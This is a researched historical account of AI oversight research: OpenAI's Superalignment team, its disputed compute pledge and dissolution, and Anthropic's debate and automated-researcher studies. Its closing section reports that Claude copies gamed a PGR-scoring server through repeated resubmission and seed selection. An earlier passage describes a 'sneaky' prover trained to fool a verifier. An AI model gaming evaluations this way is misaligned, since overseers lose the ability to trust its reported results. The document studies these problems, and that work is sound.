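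The poor result on reward modelling matters most because RLHF depends on reward models. If a small model's labels are a fair substitute for human judgments of a superhuman system, a PGR of 0.1 means that those judgments would bring out little of the system's ability to recognise good behaviour. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly without further work. They could reach a PGR of 0.3 to 0.4 by adding the training on conversations and stopping at the best moment, but identifying that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman system.

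They called their methods proofs of concept and gave two reasons why even the good results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also learned from text in which people discussed many of the test tasks, but such text may not exist for superhuman skills.

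The first problem could be serious. In one experiment, they added the teacher's answer to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence reward. Even in the normal set-up, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later supported this with theoretical bounds suggesting that a strong model should not be trained too long on weak labels.

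Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, but they also did not train another model against them, as RLHF would require. Doing so might have exposed errors that model could exploit. Their wider plan assumed that large models would not be deceptive before fine-tuning and that the first automated researchers would be only moderately superhuman, though they said neither assumption was necessarily valid.

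Still, the experiment gave researchers a number they could try to improve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Claude agents later reached a PGR of 0.97 with two small models, but that their best method produced no significant gain on a production model.

### Critics for code and solutions that people can check

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and two papers by its researchers came out that summer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended the critique research from summaries to code. They used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. For most of the training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, described them, and then ranked critiques of the altered version. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could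 easily tell whether a critique mentioned them.

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote reviews about as complete as its own, with fewer imaginary bugs than it reported but more than people reported alone.

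McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to a person, who lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters judged such answers similarly poor in only 6% of cases. Part of this difference may come from how the critic selected answers for review.

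OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to integrate critics similar to those in this research into the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. But nobody had yet shown that the critics led to better models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs would improve training, because testing this directly was too expensive. Their code samples were also short, while a bug in a real program may be spread over many lines and hard to explain. Critiques are only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and the researchers did not know whether further steps would work.

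Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. They first trained a model solely for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

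Their alternative resembles debate. A large model, the prover, plays two roles against a much smaller verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. Each round starts with a new verifier, which trains on solutions from earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax".

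The relative size of the two models also mattered. The method worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, but failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than that or as large as the prover. A bigger obstacle is that training requires the correct answer to every problem, because otherwise neither model can learn which solutions are wrong. Such answers are available for school mathematics but not for most of the research that OpenAI hoped to automate.

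### Reasons to continue

The results gave OpenAI no research reason to stop. Its researchers found nothing comparable to the obfuscated argument problem between 2022 and 2024. Critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and later, with a stronger model, in code. The worst result, on reward modelling, counted mainly against RLHF, which OpenAI used in its products, so it was a reason to look harder for alternatives. OpenAI also dissolved the team a year before the first of Leike's milestones was due, so the team had not missed any.

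The published experiments justified more experiments, especially on reward modelling and on whether critics improve the models they help to train. The case for a much larger program was weaker, because none of the experiments produced a method that reliably turned more computing power into better supervision of tasks people can't check. Leike told Filan in 2023 that the team still had to work out how to use its computing power wisely and might need much less than it had been promised.

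OpenAI could also have concluded that the useful parts no longer needed a separate team. After ChatGPT's success, the work of aligning current models had already moved from Leike's alignment team to other teams, and he estimated that it occupied more than a hundred people. Work on critic models that help train ChatGPT could have moved in the same way. Research on generalisation, or on catching deliberately misaligned models, was less useful to product teams and would have been harder to continue without its own team.

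## The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2026

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and dissolved it in mid-May 2024, ten months into a four-year plan. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, had both just resigned. Leike blamed the company's priorities and a shortage of computing power, and several people who knew the team's work supported his account. OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research arm. Much of the argument since has been about whether OpenAI gave the team the computing power it had promised.

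### A fifth of the compute

In this dispute, "compute" means access to GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI worded its pledge in two ways in the same announcement. At the top, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The first wording sounds as if the team would get its chips at once, but the second could describe a total for the team to use up by mid-2027.

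From the start, news reports differed on which compute the pledge covered. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was giving the team 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips the company had yet to buy. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

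The team apparently never learned which version applied. For the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said there was never a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

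The readings differ greatly in how much compute they promised the team. The table shows how much the team would have received under each one if the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The last row is the broadest reading and assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI's compute doubled every year.

| Reading of the pledge | First three years | Fourth year | Total |
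|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute, every year | 20 a year | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's work, spread evenly | 5 a year | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of one year's work, mostly at the end | 1 or 2 a year | 14 to 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20, then 40, then 80 | 160 | 300 |

The words "to date" rule out the last reading. Under the first, OpenAI would have had to take a fifth of its existing chips away from other work in the summer of 2023. The second, an even spread, required a modest, steady budget. The third required almost nothing until mid-2026, but OpenAI would then have had to honour a three-year-old promise.

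It would be unfair to dismiss that third reading as a trick, because on Leike's schedule the team would run its automated researcher at full scale only after mid-2026 and so would need far more chips in its last year than in its first. But it would still need enough chips in the early years to find out which methods worked.

Because OpenAI fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, the team's share of the company's chips would also have shrunk as the company bought more. If compute doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, even under the generous first reading.

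It was also unclear whose work counted toward the pledge. OpenAI pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but said it expected many teams to contribute. Under this wording, OpenAI could have counted chips that other teams used for related research, but probably not those used for the routine work of making ChatGPT safer, because it described the new team's work as an addition to that.

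### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and replaced him on an interim basis with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Fortune (2023) reported. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. Hundreds of employees then said they would leave for Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. The board reinstated Altman five days after the firing, and Sutskever voted in favour, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

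Board member Helen Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that Altman's firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust", a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated. Her account conflicts with the idea that Superalignment ended because people who cared about safety lost a fight with people who wanted to sell products. Sutskever had complained to the board in a memo that Altman set executives against each other and showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed this under oath in 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Natasha McCauley, who also voted to fire Altman, testified that the board doubted it could trust what Altman was telling it.

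Concerns about trust and safety overlapped, since the people who distrusted Altman expected him to be in charge of very powerful AI. Sutskever had said that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as a person in every area), according to Fortune (2025). But none of these statements mentions the Superalignment team or its compute.

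The crisis damaged the team mainly by removing Sutskever. He publicly regretted his part in the firing and lost his board seat. He never returned to work, though he remained an employee until May. According to some reports he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no role in directing it after Thanksgiving, which was the day after the reinstatement. They also said nobody else on the team had enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its compute.

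### The resignations

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In his post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

Leike, who resigned the same week, was less polite. He explained his decision in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking ..." (Fortune, 2024). He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". For several months, he wrote, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and the research was getting harder to do.

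OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company. At least six other safety researchers, from different teams, had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

Friendly farewells and silence are weak evidence here. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that restriction, and that they stood to lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign or broke the agreement. Altman said he had not known about this provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that it was changing the paperwork. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for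 their jobs, their equity or both, though Leike criticised the company under his own name.

Sutskever gave his own reason for leaving in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit. "I had a big new vision", he said, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. Unlike Leike's posts, this account came more than a year after he left, and by then he was running a company built on that vision.

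### What the team asked for and what it got

Leike had just resigned in anger, so his complaint alone would be hard to assess, but Kahn's sources add detail to it. They said OpenAI reset each team's compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment's was far below 20%. Between resets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra GPUs for new projects, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati and others were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

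All six sources agreed that the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but they disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, Sutskever's loss of influence caused much of the shortage. If the sixth is right, OpenAI was already reluctant to give the team compute while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leading the team and sitting on the board, so his departure explains less. Both accounts could be partly true, because a shortage that began in the summer could have become worse in the winter.

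The first figure appeared two years later, in April 2026, when the *New Yorker* reported that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that is a share of the company's total at the time, and the total had doubled since July 2023, the team was getting 2 to 4 units a year on the table's scale. This is far below the 20 units of the first reading and short of the 5 units of an even spread. It would be enough under the third reading, by which OpenAI would not yet have broken its promise in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team before anyone could see whether it would provide the large final instalment.

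The refused requests are better evidence than the percentage because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the pledge. They show that the team wanted to run experiments it lacked the chips for, and one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. But researchers at any AI company probably want more compute than they get. Kahn did not report how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests, so it is unclear how far the company singled this team out.

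It is also unclear what the company did with the chips instead. Leike's remark about "shiny products" suggests that they went to products, but some may have gone to research on more capable models, which is a different priority even if it eventually makes money. The people involved are also hard to sort into a safety camp and a profit camp. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Bloomberg that those interested in safety, like Sutskever, wanted to spend significant resources on it, and those interested in profits, like Altman, did not. But Murati, who took part in the decisions on the team's requests, had told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable about Altman leading the company to AGI, Fortune reported.

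Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and a company with that much funding can usually pay for a team of 25. But the money didn't guarantee enough GPUs for everyone, so the Superalignment team had to compete for them with every other group in the company. Leike had to persuade people above him who had other uses for the same chips. In contrast, Ought's leaders controlled the whole organisation, so they could move to a product while it had three years of spending in reserve.

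### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, answered Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to "match the stakes of each new model". In the passages Kahn quoted, they did not dispute Leike's statement that the team had struggled for compute. They described an approach with "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step" and said that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

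Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This would be an odd criticism of Superalignment, because the team's work was mostly experimental. The two approaches differed mainly in their time horizon. Testing a model shortly before its release can find its faults, but it does little to show how people could supervise a system whose work they can't judge, which is the problem the Superalignment team was set up to solve.

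The company's other explanation was that it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them apart. The journalist Aaron Holmes reported this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, published by the news site *The Information* about two weeks after the resignations. He was willing to defend the change, but he also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

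There is a reasonable case for spreading the work across teams, since researchers who sit with the people training the next model may see that model earlier and get their methods adopted more easily. OpenAI had written in July 2023 that it expected many teams to help, from inventing new methods to putting them into use. Its use of critic models in rating ChatGPT's answers was a step in this direction.

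But a team with its own leader and budget can notice that it isn't getting its 20%, and its leader can complain. Once the researchers belonged to a larger department, it became much harder to add up the compute used for superintelligence alignment, or even to agree on which projects to include. OpenAI could have kept the team and appointed new leaders, as it did in 2021, when Christiano left and Leike took over the alignment team. Its method changed, but the team survived. The 2024 resignations therefore explain when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team better than they explain why.

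### No research result among the stated reasons

None of the people quoted in these accounts gave a research result as a reason for ending the program. Leike wrote about priorities and compute, Kahn's sources talked about compute and influence, and Sutskever mentioned a new vision. Altman and Brockman preferred testing current models, which is a view about how to do safety research, but they cited no failed experiment. The group's best-known experiment had worked poorly on reward models, so a sceptical executive could have argued that the approach was not ready for a fifth of the company's compute. If anyone at OpenAI made that argument, it has not become public.

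Results may still have played a part. Executives who refuse a request for GPUs may well think the project is unpromising, and neither McGrew nor Murati explained the refusals to Kahn. But the order of events does not suggest that OpenAI rewarded results. The weak-to-strong paper came out in December 2023. If published work had earned the team more compute, its requests should have become easier to get approved that winter, but according to five people, they became harder.

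If the shortage held up the team's more ambitious experiments, as Kahn's source said, then OpenAI's decisions about compute were part of the reason the team had produced only modest evidence by May 2024. By contrast, when the debate experiments ended, Barnes explained within months which problem had convinced her team to move on.

OpenAI had justified the team in 2023 by saying that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and there is no indication in the statements from May 2024 that OpenAI had come to expect it later. Brockman and Altman wrote that the stakes were rising with each new model, which if anything is a reason to do more of this research.

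### Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

The dispute came up indirectly in a federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His lawyers raised safety staffing to argue that the company had put profit first. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to limit discussion of the subject, telling the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported.

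According to Piedmont Exedra, Sutskever testified on 11 May that OpenAI had formed the Superalignment team to research how to keep "unbelievably powerful AI" controlled and safe, and that the team was doing "the most important work for the long term". His testimony makes it less likely that he had lost faith in the research, although he was praising a team he had founded. It doesn't explain why OpenAI closed the team.

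Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the company came to focus less on research and more on commercial products during her years there (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and she was particularly concerned about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI. Late in 2024, OpenAI told her it would dissolve the team. She could look for another job at the company but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work.

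According to the Mendocino Voice, Campbell said she learned at the same time that OpenAI would also disband Superalignment, which conflicts with the older reports. Kahn had reported that team's dissolution in May, while OpenAI was still reassigning its members, and his date is much more likely to be right. Campbell may have misremembered after eighteen months, or the Voice's reporter may have treated two events as one. The mistake does little to weaken her account of her own team.

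OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether AI development required massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is surprising given Leike's complaint, because his plan required enormous amounts of compute for research he considered central to that mission. Former safety staff evidently did not all want the same thing. Some safety work, such as Campbell's on the concentration of power, needs few chips, while experiments that train many versions of a large model need many.

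The defence called Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety", he said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He mentioned teams that build guardrails, prepare for dangerous capabilities, set rules for how models should behave and investigate misuse. His examples of safeguards included training models to respond correctly and monitoring how people use them after release.

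Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff is eight times the size of the Superalignment team, but the comparison is misleading. Most of the work he described seems to be aligning current models, which already occupied more than a hundred people outside Leike's team in 2023. His figure shows that OpenAI had a substantial safety staff in 2026, but not how many of them studied how to supervise systems that people can't check. Kolter also arrived three months after OpenAI dissolved the team, so he has no first-hand experience of the company's priorities during the period in dispute.

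OpenAI's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert witness on non-profit organisations hired by Musk's side, whether a lack of money prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. By then the non-profit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer answered only that it could have had more. The question was meant to help OpenAI, but it also makes it harder to blame a lack of money for cuts to safety research. However, that valuation dates from 2026, two years after the decisions about Superalignment's GPUs.

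On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, as Fortune (2026) noted, and it was not asked whether the company kept its compute pledge or why it closed the Superalignment team. The testimony is still useful because the witnesses gave it under oath and were cross-examined, and the outcome of the case does not affect its credibility.

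### The people and the work after May 2024

Leike went to Anthropic, where he continued to work on oversight, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Both leaders of OpenAI's program thus took the problem to competitors, much as Irving had taken debate to DeepMind. The rest of the team initially stayed at OpenAI under its new arrangements, and the papers on code critics and readable solutions came out that summer.

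OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety work. On 25 September 2024 Altman announced a team called Mission Alignment, headed by Joshua Achiam, according to *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a profile of Achiam by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The team was separate from Superalignment, despite the similar name. About a month later OpenAI disbanded Campbell's AGI Readiness team. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment too and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He had since left the company, according to the profile, which was published that July.

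Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI, though each of these changes may have had a sensible explanation. The teams Kolter listed suggest that safety work tied to the models OpenAI was selling was more secure. This pattern fits the commercial explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief among OpenAI's leaders in learning about safety from one model at a time.

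In an interview with the *New Yorker*, Altman said that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work, and promised only that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. He said this two years after OpenAI dissolved the team, so it is better evidence of his attitude in 2026 than of his reasons in 2024.

The Superalignment plan's idea of an automated researcher has since become more central to OpenAI. In October 2025 the company said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had reached the first goal. Leike and Sutskever wanted their automated researcher to work on alignment, whereas the new goal is for AI research in general. The March 2028 target is about eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline of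 July 2027.

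## Anthropic: oversight research that continued and changed form, 2022–2026

When Leike joined Anthropic at the end of May 2024, the company had been publishing research on scalable oversight for a year and a half. It first tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable chatbot, then studied debate. The early results were no more conclusive than OpenAI's, but Anthropic continued the work, and by 2026 copies of Claude were running some of its oversight experiments.

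### The sandwiching experiment of 2022

Sandwiching needs a task that people do badly alone and that a model can help with despite making mistakes. Bowman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such tasks existed for the models of 2022. They tried two multiple-choice tests. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a story.

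The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, then answered 100 different questions alone.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
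| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher on both tasks than the model's best result alone. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, they found it useful to ask about each option in a fresh conversation and check whether the replies were consistent. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

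They also believed confidently stated falsehoods when they knew too little to catch them. Even their most confident answers were a weak safeguard. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

The set-up was also easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, whereas someone supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have the correct answers. The table leaves out two participants, one from each group, who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. Bowman and colleagues removed them because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but acknowledged that this made it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

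"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that researchers could start testing oversight methods on existing question sets, and called for trials of debate and recursive reward modelling. It said plain conversation was unlikely to be enough to oversee more capable systems. The assistant in its experiments made mistakes but had no incentive to mislead anyone. Debate creates that incentive, because one debater has to defend a wrong answer.

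### Debate between language models

By late 2023, debate was the main item on the oversight agenda that Samuel Bowman, who had led the sandwiching study, was pursuing at Anthropic and New York University (NYU). Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, explained how it differed from OpenAI's version. The judge reads the whole exchange instead of following one branch of a tree, and may decline to pick a winner if neither side makes a complete case. This was partly a response to obfuscated arguments, since the judge no longer has to accept an argument just because nobody found its flaw. Some questions therefore go unanswered. Bowman conceded that the method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, a case that Irving and colleagues had hoped to cover.

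NYU first tested debate with human debaters because models weren't reliable enough. Most of the debaters came from the university's competitive debate team, and they argued about QuALITY stories that the judges had not read. The judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time, about ten points better than when they questioned a single "consultant", who argued for one answer whether or not it was right. After several months of practice, judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

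Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* asks whether models at the level of Claude 2 could support research on debate at all. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had run into trouble because the models failed to engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent over several rounds. Radhakrishnan's team simplified the game until Claude 2 could play it:

1. A debater model reads a QuALITY story and writes one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument.
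2. A program checks every marked quotation against the story and labels it verified or unverified.
3. A judge model that has not seen the story reads both arguments and chooses an answer.
4. The debater earns more reward the more strongly the judge prefers the answer it argued for. The judge, in turn, trains on the correct answers.

Before training, the team confirmed that the debater could argue sensibly for both right and wrong answers, and that the judge did better than a "blind" judge shown only the question and the two options. During training, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a blind judge's stayed at about 67%. The advantage from reading the arguments grew from about six points to nearly eleven.

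However, stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, as they must if debate is to keep working as models improve. Radhakrishnan thought this probably reflected the limits of current models, and considered the method promising enough for Anthropic to continue working on it. The research most needed more tasks and data, followed by human judges and tests with models that try to subvert the debate.

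*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the missing result within months. It used stronger models, chiefly GPT-4 Turbo, and had them argue for three rounds. Four of its ten authors were affiliated with Anthropic. Human judges who had not read the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a consultant and 60% with no expert. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same conditions.

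Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mostly by generating several drafts and keeping the most convincing one. Model judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate with consultants. At least for these stories, being more persuasive helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, which fits Irving and colleagues' assumption that honesty has the advantage in a debate.

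However, the judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't read the story, and they could rely on verified quotations from it. Without those quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. When human judges chose wrongly, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually with badly chosen quotations.

Julian Michael, who had worked on NYU's human debates, was more cautious in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). He pointed out that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues had believed consultants about 90% of the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. A later NYU experiment with a better-calibrated judge still favoured debate. Looking across the studies, he concluded that "models aren't really that great at judging and debating". He expected debate to need about as much investment as companies put into RLHF before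 it could compete. Researchers had shown that debates help a judge, but not yet that training a model on the judge's verdicts makes it more truthful.

### Why modest results were enough

Barnes and Christiano had found a problem that might get worse as debaters improved, because a stronger model could build better obfuscated arguments. The debaters in Anthropic's experiments mostly made mistakes that better models might avoid, such as ignoring an opponent or picking a poor quotation. Bowman said in 2023 that debates on graduate-level science questions would have to wait for stronger models, which he hoped to see soon. The standard for success was also low. The 2022 and 2023 studies tested whether oversight research was possible with the models of the time, and a small success was enough to justify the next study.

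This reasoning is risky because no result can count against a method if researchers blame every disappointment on the models. Radhakrishnan's guess about debater strength looks reasonable in hindsight, because Khan and colleagues found the missing effect with stronger models. But Michael's call for much more investment would be hard to refute without spending the money.

Anthropic probably did not make that investment. The article list on its Alignment Science Blog, which runs to July 2026, includes no paper on debate. The list is incomplete, since it also omits Radhakrishnan's update and the paper by Khan and colleagues. But many recent entries are about finding hidden objectives, monitoring for sabotage and auditing models before release, so debate had probably lost its central place.

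### Leike's team

Leike announced on X that he would "continue the superalignment mission" at Anthropic with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one. Leike already had some contact with Anthropic's work; Radhakrishnan's update thanks him and Irving. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had co-written OpenAI's papers on weak-to-strong generalization and readable solutions, later worked with Leike at Anthropic.

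The company had long-term safety work besides his. In *The Checklist*, published in September 2024, Bowman described leading a technical safety group with a broad, long-term mandate.

Leike's announcement gave no headcount or budget to compare with the roughly 25 people and the disputed fifth of compute at OpenAI. Later papers offer indirect evidence of his team's resources. The team tested one method on Anthropic's production training systems, and a related study used an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's researchers mention a shortage of people, not of compute. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from January 2025, includes scalable oversight among the open problems and says the team lacked the capacity to pursue many of the listed directions. The lack of complaints about compute is weak evidence that the team had enough, because researchers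 are unlikely to criticize the company's allocation of chips on its own blog.

Much of the oversight work in 2025 went badly. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike wrote that his colleagues had spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success, and had made little progress. They didn't really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had correct labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques couldn't help.

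Even so, Leike was more optimistic about alignment than ever. Fairly simple training data had almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour in Claude, and Claude was writing nearly all of the research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Leike still aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. He thought this could succeed without solving fuzzy tasks first, because many parts of alignment research have a metric to improve, such as performance gap recovered (PGR).

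A reader of the post objected that copies of one model would share blind spots, with no independent group to catch their errors. The reader also argued that small judgment calls occur throughout all research, from structuring code to choosing what to plot, so nobody can separate and check them.

### Nine copies of Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of the part of this plan that has a number to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude the problem that OpenAI's team had studied in 2023, which is how a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels. The study went as follows:

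1. The researchers chose two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's results had been worst.
2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. Their best PGR was 0.23.
3. They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction. The copies shared a forum and a code store. A separate server held the correct answers and returned only a PGR.
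4. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and read one another's findings. After five days and 800 combined hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of each copy's work.

The copies were less effective without different starting points. They soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow also hurt their performance.

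The figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated because the copies could submit answers as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test data. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and learned from the new score whether the change was correct. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a separate mathematics task, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic reported that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

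Performance on new tasks is therefore better evidence. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where it scored about twice the human baseline. The second-best method achieved 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in coding.

The production test was less encouraging, and the two accounts of it differ. Anthropic's summary describes the method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 as the most effective, while Wen and colleagues call it one of the top methods and list its original PGR as 0.78. The method has the strong model compare the replies under several wordings, uses the results to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and trains on corrected labels. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the gain of half a point was within the noise. The method that reached 0.97 was a different one,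 so this failure is weak evidence about how it would perform.

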